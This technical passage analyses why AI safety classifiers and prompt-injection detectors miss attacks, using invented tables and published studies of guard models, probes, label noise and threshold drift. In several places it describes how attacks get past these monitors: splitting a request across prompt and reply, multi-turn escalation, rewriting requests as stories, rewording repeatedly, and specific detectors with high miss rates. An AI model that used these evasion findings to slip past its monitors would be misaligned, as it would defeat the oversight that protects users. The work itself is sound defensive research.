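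It then sets each model's threshold separately, so that all three flag 1% of the same benign traffic, and trains each size with five seeds. The invented results are:

| Model size | Miss rate on familiar groups | Miss rate on held-out groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5.4% | 31% |
| 4 billion | 4.8% | 22% |
| 16 billion | 4.5% | 14% |

Model size hardly matters on familiar groups, but on held-out groups the largest model misses less than half as many attacks as the smallest. Its training data contain no new groups, so its better pretraining or greater size must have reduced the extra error on unfamiliar attacks. The team's 4-billion-parameter model is therefore model-limited on the held-out-group test. This is compatible with the earlier experiment, which suggested that the model is also coverage-limited.

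### Size, pretraining and form

A "better model" can be larger, better pretrained or built differently, and each of these needs its own control.

Even within one model family, size is hard to isolate because the larger versions may have had more or better pretraining. It is easier to isolate pretraining by keeping the size fixed and changing the starting point. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers*, which introduced Anthropic's guard models of that name. They used three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku. One had only been pretrained, and the other two had been trained further, one to be helpful, honest and harmless and the other to be helpful even with harmful requests. They then trained a classifier from each version with the same data and settings.

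The version with only pretraining made the best input and output classifiers. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the extra training left biases that conflicted with the task. For example, a model that has learned to treat every discussion of explosives as harmful must unlearn this to flag only chemical weapons. Comparing a chat model of one size with a purely pretrained model of another could therefore give a misleading result about the effect of size.

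A builder can isolate the effect of a classifier's form by keeping the underlying model and the examples fixed and changing only how the classifier produces its score. Sharma and colleagues compared a guard model that completes a sentence saying whether the conversation was harmful, with its probability for each ending giving the score, against one with a newly added layer that computes the score directly. Completing the sentence worked better, especially for classifying inputs. This may be because it is closer to what the model did in pretraining and adds no new weights that could overfit. They still chose the added layer for outputs because it made scoring a response during generation simpler.

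Changing a classifier's form can improve detection as much as a large increase in size. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, which predates the probe study described above, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reused the protected model's computations. Fine-tuning only that model's final layer gave better detection than a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size. A linear probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no extra computation.

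These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the classifier's form, though. A probe is tiny, but it reads activations from the full protected model, so replacing a small guard model with a probe on a large model also changes the size of the model behind the classifier.

### A grid of data and model sizes

The cheapest plan is to vary the model at one amount of data and then vary the data with one model. This gives one row and one column of a table, and the team has to guess the rest. The full table might look like this:

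| Model size (invented) | 10 groups of 500 | 20 groups of 500 | 40 groups of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 42% | 35% | 31% |
| 4 billion | 38% | 29% | 22% |
| 16 billion | 36% | 24% | 14% |

The entries are miss rates on the 10 held-out groups. Making the model 16 times larger lowers the miss rate by only 6 points with 10 training groups, but by 17 points with 40. If the team had compared model sizes on only 10 training groups to save compute, it could have decided against a larger model, even though the larger model helps much more when the training data are more varied.

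The difference between those two gains is the interaction. Write E(m, g) for the miss rate of a model with m billion parameters trained on g groups. Then

I = [E(1, 40) − E(16, 40)] − [E(1, 10) − E(16, 10)] = 17 − 6 = 11 points

If I is zero, the effects of data and model size add up, and two separate sweeps are enough. The formula of Rosenfeld and colleagues assumes this, because its term for model size is the same at every amount of data. A team should check the interaction before extrapolating with that formula.

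The interaction can also be negative. A better pretrained model may need fewer examples to learn the same boundary. It would then help most when data are scarce, and a smaller model would catch up as the training set grew. It's hard to predict which pattern will occur.

With five seeds per cell and a standard deviation of 1.5 points between seeds, the standard error of I is 2 × 1.5/√5, or 1.3 points. The choice of training groups adds to this error, so the team should repeat the smaller sets with different groups. A full grid with one draw of groups takes 45 runs. The four corners take 20 and are enough to estimate the interaction, but not to show whether the gains level off in between.

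### Three sweeps of Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues ran the most relevant published scaling experiments. They varied model size, amount of data and variety of data in three separate sweeps, and in each they measured the share of attacks the classifiers caught under fixed limits on false positives.

Larger models consistently caught more attacks in a comparison of classifiers trained from five sizes of model in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, with the same settings and amount of data. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved substantially as a classifier when trained on larger subsets of the training set. Using more transformations, such as translation and paraphrase, to diversify the synthetic examples also generally helped, in an experiment that used a quarter of the full amount of training text.

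The test included 5,681 held-out jailbreak attempts, built from techniques and transformations that the researchers had left out of the training set. Some were entirely new, and some were designed to get past classifiers. Among input classifiers, larger models had a smaller gap between familiar and held-out attempts, as in the invented example. Greater size seems to have reduced error on unfamiliar groups as well as familiar ones.

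All three changes helped, so these classifiers had more than one limit. The Haiku classifiers were limited by the amount of training data over the range tested, and the Claude 3 Sonnet classifiers were limited by the model. More varied examples would probably have helped as well.

The results are weaker evidence about which change would have helped most. The size and data sweeps used different models, so we can't tell whether the largest model would have gained more or less from extra data than Haiku did. Sharma and colleagues also didn't retune the settings for each size. The size sweep therefore exaggerates the benefit of size if the shared settings suited the large models best, and understates it if they suited the small models best.

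The 5,681 held-out attempts also make the test look more precise than it is, because they all target the same ten questions about chemical weapons. Questions can differ a lot in difficulty. In a separate red-teaming exercise with ten other questions, the hardest had 4 successful reports and the easiest had more than 30. If attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is far below 5,681. This matters more for estimating how well classifiers would do on other questions than for comparing them on the same attempts.

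Surprisingly, classifiers that read only the model's outputs did better on the held-out attempts than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues give two likely reasons. Although the attempts were new as inputs, the responses to them may have looked much like those in the training data. The held-out attacks were also more likely to degrade the model's answers, which may have made those answers look more suspicious. A team testing an output classifier should therefore group attempts by the form of the output.

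Increasing the classifier's size also seemed to reduce false alarms. The finished classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, which contains much harder science questions. At the same attack detection rate, larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless chemistry questions. The researchers conclude that these false alarms mostly come from the classifiers' limited capability.

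But data can reduce the same kind of error. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues removed the synthetic harmless requests they had generated from a list of permitted topics and kept only a general pool of benign text. Including the synthetic requests improved detection at a fixed false-positive limit by over 40%. A classifier that can't distinguish a harmless chemistry question from a dangerous one needs a higher flagging threshold to stay within that limit, so it misses more attacks. A team with this problem could try adding more kinds of harmless text that resemble attacks before moving to a larger model.

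### A probe that stopped improving

By contrast, the probe that Cunningham and colleagues built for the next generation of these classifiers stopped improving at about a quarter of its training data. They mention this in one sentence and don't plot a learning curve, so we don't know how quickly the gains disappeared.

One explanation is that a linear probe can express only simple rules, and a quarter of the data was enough to find a good one. Another is that the other three quarters were redundant. The researchers made their training data with a synthetic pipeline like that of Sharma and colleagues, which produces many variations on the same requests, so a large random sample may already contain nearly everything useful in the full set.

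There is good evidence that the probe was model-limited. On the same data, reading every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 let fewer attacks through than reading only some of them. Two changes to the training objective each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it further. One averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, which stops a single odd token from deciding the result, and the other gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful. The probe may still be model-limited after these changes.

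The labels don't seem to be the cause. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on graded scores from a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4 and found that the yes-or-no labels from their synthetic pipeline worked about equally well. The two sets of labels could still share some mistakes.

None of this rules out redundant data, because a probe can improve when it reads more layers even if every additional example is a near-copy of one it has seen. The team could test for redundancy by training a guard model on the same quarter of the data and then on all of it. An improvement would mean that the remaining exchanges contain something useful that the probe can't learn. If the guard model didn't improve either, redundancy would be the more likely explanation.

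The earlier Haiku classifiers did improve with more data from a similar pipeline. This makes it somewhat more likely that the probe, rather than the data, is the limit, but the datasets were different and may have differed greatly in size.

If the probe limits performance, the limit is fairly mild. The probe stopped more attacks than a guard model about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5, and almost as many as a guard model fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 itself, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Training on new kinds of attack might still have helped, because the flat curve came from random subsets of the existing data.

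### Probe design and training data at Google DeepMind

Kramár and colleagues more directly compared changing the model's design with changing the data. On long inputs, as described in the first section, either change removed most of the misses. They also measured how much each change helped across all their tests, using the same weighted average of error rates they used to set thresholds.

| Classifier | Trained on long inputs? | Weighted error | Miss rate on multi-turn attacks | Miss rate on attacks rewritten as stories |
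|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | No | 3.53% | 36% | 43% |
| Attention probe | Yes | 2.38% | 29% | 36% |
| Chosen new design | No | 2.64% | 26% | 42% |
| Design from automated search | No | 2.53% | 32% | 28% |

Overall, a better design improved detection almost as much as the additional data did. Neither change came close to solving detection of the other two kinds of attack. Every probe in the table missed more than a quarter of multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts harmlessly and becomes malicious over several messages. The miss rates in a column aren't strictly comparable, because the probes had different false-positive rates.

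The training set had 1,928 short attacks and only 41 multi-turn ones, so a shortage of multi-turn examples is a plausible cause. A team could test this by varying only the number of multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both a good design and diverse training data.

The best design also depends on the test. The researchers trained the same probes on 12 public datasets, with training and test examples from the same source. The ordinary attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.975, level with the best designs from the automated search. Attention probes that used the highest score in the text instead of an average did slightly worse, at 0.969. Their advantage on long inputs came from handling a difference between training and deployment, and these datasets had no such difference. A team that compared designs only on test examples from the same source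 as the training data would probably have chosen the wrong one for long inputs.

Kramár and colleagues also compared model sizes without training a classifier, by giving three Gemini 2.5 models the same instructions for spotting cyberattack requests. The weighted error was 3.71% for Flash-Lite, the cheapest, 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro, the most expensive. Flash did better than Flash-Lite mainly because it missed only 6% of attacks in long inputs, while Flash-Lite missed 55%. Pro brought no further gain. The difference between Flash and Pro is small compared with the uncertainty, so it doesn't show that the larger model is worse.

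### Guard models that gain little from size

In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of the guard model Qwen3Guard on the same data and found almost no benefit from size. To make the data, they took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite them in several formats, including conversations, logs of one agent using tools, and logs of several agents working together.

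All three benchmarks differ from the training data. ATBench contains agent logs in an unfamiliar format. In PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, the classifier must judge whether behaviour breaks a written policy included with each example. The table gives F1 scores multiplied by 100.

| Guard model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, before fine-tuning | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
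| 4 billion, before fine-tuning | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| 0.6 billion, fine-tuned | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| 4 billion, fine-tuned | 67.1 | 65.8 | 74.7 |
| 8 billion, fine-tuned | 66.8 | 65.8 | 75.0 |

Before fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model was much better than the smallest on DynaBench, but both were nearly useless on the other two benchmarks. After fine-tuning on the new formats, all the sizes performed about the same, and the largest gain from size was about one point.

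Changes to the data made more difference. Leaving the single-agent logs out of the smallest model's training set lowered its score by about 4 points on ATBench and PolicyGuardBench and by 1 point on DynaBench. This looks like an effect of coverage, but those logs make up 3,992 of the 8,482 examples, so the drop could also come from having less data. Pham and colleagues don't report results for a thinned training set of the same reduced size, which would help separate the two. In another test, adding examples based on the written policies in PolicyGuardBench's own training set raised the score on that benchmark by 5.5 points and barely changed the other two.

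The training method mattered most. Pham and colleagues' method teaches the model to represent the same case similarly in every format, and penalises confidence that varies between formats. Replacing it with ordinary classification training, using the same model and examples, lowered the average score by 13 points. A team that sees no improvement from a larger model should therefore consider its training method before concluding that it needs more data.

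This experiment may understate the value of size. F1 depends on each model's default cut-off, and a larger model could have an advantage at a 1% false-positive rate that F1 doesn't show. The models also had extensive guard training before this experiment, so only the last stage of their training data was the same by design.

Comparisons between released guard models are even weaker evidence about the effect of size. On ATBench, Pham and colleagues measured a score of 71.1 for AgentDoG-4B, a model built for agent logs. PolicyGuard-4B, built to detect policy violations, scored 7.1, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored 7.3. PolicyGuard-4B had the highest score on PolicyGuardBench, 87.6. AgentDoG-4B and PolicyGuard-4B have the same nominal size, so their different training seems to explain these scores much better than capacity does.

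Model size helped consistently in the Constitutional Classifiers experiments but little here, and the amount and variety of training data may be part of the reason. Pham and colleagues started with only 1,000 cases. If data and size interact as they do in the invented grid, larger models would show little benefit on such a small set, even if they would help a lot with more data. The range of sizes could also matter, since Anthropic's smallest model may have been too weak for the task while Qwen3Guard's smallest was already adequate. Fomin's probes also gave mixed results, with a large difference between model families but no gain from 8 to 70 billion parameters within one family. Settling the question would require varying both model size and the amount of training data on a single dataset.

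### A classifier that changes with the deployed model

Some developers may get a larger classifier without deciding to build one, because their deployed model is also the classifier. Anthropic's self-assessment system works this way. After Claude responds, a hidden instruction prompts it to assess the conversation for signs of harm. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the system sends conversations to offline review and doesn't block anything itself.

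On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with that classifier. Attacks that both miss aren't counted, so the true miss rate could be higher than 22%.

The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, in *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, reports that each assessment takes about ten extra tokens and adds less than 2% to computing costs, because the model has already processed the conversation. It also says that detection may improve as the models become more capable. This is plausible, since the classifier's pretraining changes with every new Claude model. To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to train two Claude models on the same self-assessment examples and compare them on the same conversations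 at the same false-positive rate.

Anthropic's researchers also ran a kind of held-out-group test, removing examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the training data. Claude still caught 90% of those threats. We would need the detection rate of a version trained on such examples to calculate the gap between the two, but the result suggests that a capable model can recognise some kinds of harm that its classifier training never covered.

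However, fraud and cyberattacks were not new to Claude, because a large language model's pretraining data contain a lot of text about both. The same problem affects any comparison between models on held-out groups. Even if the classifier's training data are identical, a newer or larger model's pretraining data may include descriptions of the test attacks, or even the benchmark itself. This could explain part of the advantage of the invented team's 16-billion-parameter model. To check, the team can repeat the comparison on unpublished attacks that its red-teamers wrote after all three models had finished pretraining.

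## Other faults that look like a shortage of data or capacity

The experiments so far depend on four assumptions: the classifier's input contains enough information to recognise an attack, the labels are correct, the threshold suits the scores, and attacks and benign examples have few incidental differences. If any of these is false, the classifier can perform as badly as one with too little data or too small a model, and the team may pay for more data or a larger model that can't fix the problem.

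### Shortcuts in the training data

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but is not what makes an input an attack. Holding out a dataset can expose shortcuts that identify that dataset. But a shortcut shared by every dataset works just as well on the held-out one, so the test does not expose it.

Kale and Vishwanath found such a case in linear probes for prompt injection. They ran agents built on six open models in AgentDojo, which simulates banking, office, Slack and travel applications. The probe reads the agent's activations just before each action and should flag those where the agent has just read injected text. In the standard evaluation, the negative examples are the other moments of the same attacked runs. They come earlier or later in the conversation than the positive examples, and the agent has usually just read less text.

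A logistic regression can exploit both differences without any input from the model. Using seven numbers for position and text length, it reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on applications it was trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 on new ones. The probes scored 0.97 to 1.00. So even the held-out-group test, on new applications, couldn't show whether a probe detects injections.

Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with its clean twin, the same moment of the same task without the injection. They also tested look-alikes, which are harmless notices in the attack's formatting, and harmless instructions meant for a human reader. The standard probe flagged most examples of all three kinds. To fix this, they trained on matched negatives, which are harmless examples that share the attack's position or formatting. They added the twins, the look-alikes, other moments from clean runs, and some attacks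 stripped of their formatting. Together, these additions were roughly a tenth the size of the standard training set.

The table gives medians over the six models, in applications that the probes had trained on.

| Classifier and training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | AUROC, attack against twin | Successful attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
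| Standard probe, standard data | 80% | 98% | 90% | 0.87 | 79% |
| New classifier, standard data | 59% | 95% | 81% | 0.92 | 91% |
| New classifier, matched negatives | 17% | 11% | 33% | 0.98 | 95% |

The false alarm figures use the default threshold of 0.5. The last column counts only attacks that worked on the agent and uses a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications.

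The middle row separates the effects of the data and the classifier. The new classifier is still linear but uses a different training method, with a penalty on large weights. That change alone cut false alarms on twins from 80% to 59%, and the new data then cut them to 17%. Most of the gain in catching attacks, 12 of 16 points, came from the classifier instead. A team that had changed both at once might have credited the data with the whole improvement.

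Another experiment added each kind of example separately. Its first row differs slightly from the table above because the probes read a different layer.

| Training data | Twins flagged | Twins flagged, new applications | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Successful attacks caught, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard data | 57% | 39% | 96% | 85% | 76% |
| With all moments of clean runs | 26% | 26% | 91% | 54% | 97% |
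| With clean moments from other positions | 45% | 33% | 94% | 80% | 86% |
| With twins | 22% | 24% | 89% | 50% | 91% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 16% | 12% | 42% | 74% |
| With attacks without formatting | 64% | 38% | 96% | 87% | 77% |
| With twins and look-alikes | 16% | 6% | 9% | 26% | 78% |
| With all additions | 17% | 6% | 11% | 33% | 82% |

The third row controls for the amount of clean data. It adds as many clean moments as the twins do, but from other points in the conversation, and it helps much less, so the clean examples had to match the attacks in position. Adding look-alikes removed the formatting shortcut, but the probe still flagged many twins, so it needed both look-alikes and twins.

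The repair was also specific to the one attack template used in all the training look-alikes. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other templates, the repaired probe still flagged a median of 49%, compared with 11% for the training template.

In new applications, the repaired probe still raised few false alarms, but its detection was weaker. At the default threshold, it flagged only 58% of attacks without formatting, compared with 95% for the standard probe. With the threshold from the training applications, the repaired probe caught 82% of successful attacks and the standard probe 80%. With a threshold set on the new application's own traffic, the repaired probe caught 74% and the standard probe 87%.

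The results also depended on the model. With the threshold set to flag 5% of twins, the repaired probe caught 96% of attacks on Qwen3-8B but 31% on Qwen3.5-9B. Training on three applications instead of two changed the AUROC against twins by at most 0.04, so adding an application didn't close the gap. This is a weak test of coverage because there were only four applications in total.

A strict threshold can hide the shortcut. At the default threshold, the standard probe would send about 315,000 of every million tool outputs to a slower second check, while the repaired probe would send about 74,000. At the stricter threshold from the training applications, both would send about 20,000. The shortcut therefore matters most in the first stage of a cascade, where thresholds are loose.

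AgentDojo may contain another shortcut that matched negatives don't remove. It reuses one attacker account per application, so the repaired probe could partly rely on the account details. On new applications, which share none of these details, the AUROC against twins was 0.92 instead of 0.98.

Chen and colleagues also trained on pairs of attacked web pages and their clean copies. Besides the usual classification loss, they penalised the detector unless the attacked page scored higher than its copy by a set margin. Their text detector, with only 0.8 billion parameters, had an F1 of 98.3 out of 100 on HTML pages and flagged 1.35% of clean pages. GPT-6 Astra, with instructions but no extra training, had an F1 of 91.6 and flagged 14.3% of clean pages. The comparison shows that frequent false alarms from a large model don't mean the task needs an even larger one. It doesn't isolate the effect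 of pairing, since the small detector also trained on pages from the same benchmark.

The negatives should also resemble real traffic. Some detectors flag harmless prompts because they contain words typical of attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reviews work on this problem and finds no reported fix that solves it for security-related prompts taken from public sources rather than written by researchers around the trigger words.

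Any team can run the two main checks with little effort. It can train a small classifier on only length, position, source and other metadata, and remove the attack from a few hundred inputs to see whether the score falls.

### Missing context

Sometimes the classifier's input doesn't include enough of the exchange to judge it. The first Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for prompts and another that read only the replies. Cunningham and colleagues found that some attacks got through by splitting or disguising a request so that neither the prompt nor the reply looked harmful alone.

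Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt and updates its score as the model generates more text. They used the existing prompt classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, for this task. Its training data and weights stayed the same, so any improvement over its earlier use came from reading the reply as well.

Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The rate fell from 0.0187 to 0.0089 per thousand queries, but the counts are very small. If both systems had been equally vulnerable, the new one would still have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about 25% of the time.

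Context may not explain the whole difference either. The old system's reply classifier was smaller than the Haiku-based one that replaced it, and the new system used about 50% more compute, so some of the gain could come from capacity. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. Running the Haiku-based classifier on replies alone would separate the effect of context from that of size.

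When inputs lack the context needed to classify them, the unavoidable error rises. Learning curves level off at a high error rate, larger models hardly lower it, and every seed misses the same attacks. A model limit that no affordable model can overcome would produce similar results.

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 509 prompts led to a harmful reply from at least one of seven models, but only 18 did so for all seven. A classifier that reads only the prompt must give all seven exchanges the same score, even when the label describes the whole exchange. If three of the seven replies to a prompt are harmful, the classifier will be wrong about at least three of the exchanges.

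A team can check for this problem by showing labellers exactly what the classifier reads. If the labellers can't find the attacks there but can find them in the full conversation, the classifier needs more input.

The format of the input can affect detection even when no content is missing. Chen and colleagues gave models the same web pages as HTML, as Markdown and as an accessibility tree (a structured text outline of the page), and every version contained the full injection. GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.7% of attacks in its best format, and 87.7% when a flag in any of the three formats counted as a detection. Accepting a flag from any format also adds false alarms, so the gain would be smaller at a fixed false-positive rate.

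### Wrong labels and unclear policies

Label errors alone can produce the floor of a learning curve. Suppose 2% of the requests labeled as attacks in the invented team's same-group test are harmless. A good classifier passes nearly all of them, and each one it passes counts as a miss. The fitted floor for that test was also 2.0%, so label errors could explain all of it. In that case, a larger model would not lower it.

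Unnoticed attacks in the benign traffic indirectly make a classifier look weaker than it is. If they make up 0.6% of that traffic, a good classifier gives them high scores, and they count as false positives, using up 0.6 points of the 1% allowance. The team then has to raise the threshold until the classifier flags only about 0.4% of the truly harmless inputs, which causes it to miss more real attacks.

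In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues measured how unreliable safety labels can be in WildGuardMix, a public dataset of safe and harmful prompts. They selected prompts that an ensemble of three classifiers scored between 0.35 and 0.65, and six university students labelled 1,275 of them without seeing the original labels. The students' labels differed from the originals on 27.5% of the prompts, with some changing from safe to harmful and others from harmful to safe. Agreement among the students, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

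These rates don't apply to the whole dataset, because Ferrao and colleagues chose prompts that were difficult for the classifiers. But a team is most likely to suspect its model on those prompts. Training on the new labels, with the same prompts and models, raised F1 from 0.800 to 0.811. Adding the students' one-sentence descriptions of what each user wanted raised it to 0.822. These gains are small, so a team would want results from several seeds before relying on them.

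Label errors are especially common among the examples that every model gets wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) tested this on ImageNet, using a later relabelling as the truth. Of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Only 11% of these shared misses showed a single, correctly labelled object that no model recognised. The proportions may be quite different for attacks, but the result supports the earlier advice to check the labels of shared misses first. A team that collects its classifiers' misses as hard training examples will also collect many of its own label errors.

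*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviews its guard model's apparent misses on public benchmarks and judges 77% of them to be harmless text with the wrong label. This is weaker evidence, because the developers applied their own policy to their own model. They also corrected labels only where the guard disagreed with the benchmark, which can raise the guard's score but never lower it. A fairer review would also check a random sample of the cases where the two agreed and hide the guard's verdicts from the reviewers.

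Many disagreements aren't mistakes. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, divide them into three kinds:

- Labellers misunderstand or carelessly perform the task, which calls for training and quality control.
- The policy is ambiguous, for example about quoting offensive language in a lesson, and needs clearer wording.
- Labellers hold different values, so someone has to decide whose view the classifier should follow.

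In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, one human labeller marked 161 exchanges as harmful and another marked 103 in the same sample. A classifier that copied the second labeller perfectly would miss at least 58 of the first labeller's 161 cases, or 36%. More data from the second labeller would not lower that minimum.

A better model doesn't help when the boundary between classes is unclear. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tried three ways of training on posts that labellers had divided into hateful and merely offensive. None recovered accuracy on the boundary cases. In 73% of the pairs with conflicting labels, the two labellers had highlighted largely the same words as evidence, so they seem to have disagreed about where to draw the line rather than about what the post contained.

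Clearer labeling rules can greatly improve label accuracy. *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of agents hijacked by injections, began with loosely described labels, and an inspection found that fewer than one in ten labels for attacked steps were correct. After its creators rewrote the protocol around explicit rules, an audit of 1,200 agent runs found 99.6% of labels correct.

If several people label each input, a team can estimate how much error the disagreement makes unavoidable. Let p be the share of all suitable labellers who would call an input an attack. The best possible classifier sides with the majority, so its lowest achievable error rate is

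floor = average over inputs of min(p, 1 − p)

If labellers split 60 to 40 on a tenth of the inputs and agree on the rest, the lowest overall error rate a classifier can reach is 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%. This limit does not apply to the miss rate at a strict threshold.

The estimated floor can be too low or too high. Small panels make it too low. When opinion is evenly divided, for example, the minority in a panel of five averages 31%, not 50%. Unreliable estimates of p can make it too high. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) shows a case where the estimated floor was higher than the measured error of an existing image classifier, which is impossible for a true floor.

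A team should not treat the agreement rate between two labellers as a ceiling on model accuracy. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) cites simulations in which models exceeded that rate. One reason is that a model trained on many people's labels can learn the majority view, which is often easier to predict than one person's answer.

### Thresholds that no longer fit the scores

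A classifier can start to miss most attacks even though it ranks them above benign inputs as well as before. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged but changes the error rates at a fixed threshold. Suppose benign scores are normally distributed and the threshold flags 1% of them. If all scores rise by one standard deviation, the false-positive rate becomes 9.2%. If they fall by half a standard deviation, it becomes 0.2%, and the miss rate rises.

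In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured such shifts in probes for harmful prompts. They trained each probe on one version of an open model, set its threshold at 1% false positives, and applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the next version. Across 18 comparisons covering 16 updates, AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, but the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

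| Update | AUROC before and after | False-positive rate | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978, 0.973 | fell to about a twentieth | 74% to 37% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base model to chat model | 0.917, 0.911 | 1.0% to 15.1% | 40% to 79% |

A team that looked only at detection might wrongly conclude in the first case that the new model no longer represented harmful requests clearly, and in the second that the new model had made the probe much better.

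Resetting the threshold requires stored benign prompts but no new labels. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report this fix, it brought the average false-positive rate back to within 2% (relative) of its target. For the second update in the table, detection at the corrected threshold was 35%, below the original 40%, so the apparent improvement came entirely from flagging more prompts of every kind.

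A changed threshold isn't always the explanation. *Confidently Wrong* set the thresholds of released prompt-injection detectors at 1% false positives on ordinary prompts, then tested the detectors on documents containing injections that change the model's task without adding harmful content. The table shows the results before and after resetting the thresholds on harmless documents of the same kind.

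| Detector | AUROC on documents | Miss rate, old threshold | False-positive rate, old threshold | Miss rate, reset to 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.42 | 69% | 40% | 99% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86 million parameters | 0.63 | 69% | 14.5% | 96% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22 million parameters | 0.59 | 97% | 2.7% | 100% |

Resetting the thresholds raised the miss rates, because at the old thresholds the detectors flagged far too many harmless documents. These detectors can't rank the attacks above harmless text, so they need different training or a different model.

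The table also shows that a threshold can produce what looks like an effect of model size. At the old thresholds, the larger Prompt-Guard-2's miss rate is 28 percentage points lower than the smaller one's. At equal false-positive rates, the difference is 4 points. On the ordinary prompts, where both thresholds were correct, the larger model had a real advantage, missing 53% of attacks while the smaller one missed 84%.

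The paper contrasts these detectors with Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model used as a judge, with its score taken from the probability of a yes or no answer. On the same attacks, the judge had an AUROC of 0.909 but missed 80.5% of them, with a false-positive rate of only 0.1%. The paper's conclusion that the threshold was the only problem seems too strong. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.909 would still mean a miss rate of about 67% at 1% false positives. Resetting the threshold would help, but the judge probably also needs to get better at ranking attacks above benign inputs.

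Kale and Vishwanath found a clearer case with a simple filter that counts words in the latest tool output. After training with matched negatives, it ranked attacks above their clean counterparts almost perfectly in new applications, with an AUROC of 0.99. But it caught only 38% of successful attacks in those applications when it used the threshold from the training applications, which looks like a serious lack of coverage. Setting a new threshold to flag 1% of the new application's own normal tool outputs raised that to 87%, without adding attacks to the training data or changing the filter.

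## Data and capacity against attackers who adapt

Nearly all the tests so far used fixed sets of attacks, which probably understate the risk from an attacker who can keep rewording a message until it gets past the guard model. Attackers also change their methods over the months, so a fixed set goes out of date.

### Worst-case error

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define robust error as the probability that at least one permitted change to an input makes the classifier wrong:

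robust error = P(some x′ in B(x) has f(x′) ≠ y)

Here x is a random input, y its true label, f the classifier, and B(x) the set of inputs that the attacker can turn x into. Ordinary error is the special case where B(x) contains only x. For images, B(x) usually contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most a small amount ε. Text has no agreed equivalent, because an attacker can reword a whole message while keeping the harmful request.

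A classifier can have a low average error and a high robust error. Suppose an attacker can write 20 versions of each attack, and the invented guard model misses each version with probability 4.8%. If the misses are independent, at least one version gets through for 1 − 0.952^20, or 63%, of attacks. Halving the average miss rate would cut that to 38%. But if the model always misses either every version of an attack or none, the robust error is 4.8%. The team can't tell from the average miss rate where its classifier falls in this range.

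The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the builder keeps searching for the changes that raise the loss most and trains on the changed inputs:

minimise over θ: average of [ max over x′ in B(x) of loss(f_θ(x′), y) ]

where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. In practice the search for the worst x′ is approximate. Any measured robust error is therefore a lower bound, since a better search might find more failures.

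### When robustness needs more examples

Schmidt and colleagues prove that robust classification can need far more examples than ordinary classification, using a very simple model of the data. Each input is a list of d numbers. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

x = yθ + σg

where θ is an unknown list of length √d (so its entries are typically about 1 in size), g is standard Gaussian noise, and σ = c·d^(1/4) for a small constant c. When d is large, the noise in any single number swamps the signal, but there are d numbers to combine.

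One example (x, y) is enough for ordinary classification. The learner takes w = yx as its weights and classifies a new input x′ by the sign of w·x′. The signal in this score is about d, and the largest noise term is about σ²√d = c²d. If c is small enough, the classifier is wrong at most 1% of the time.

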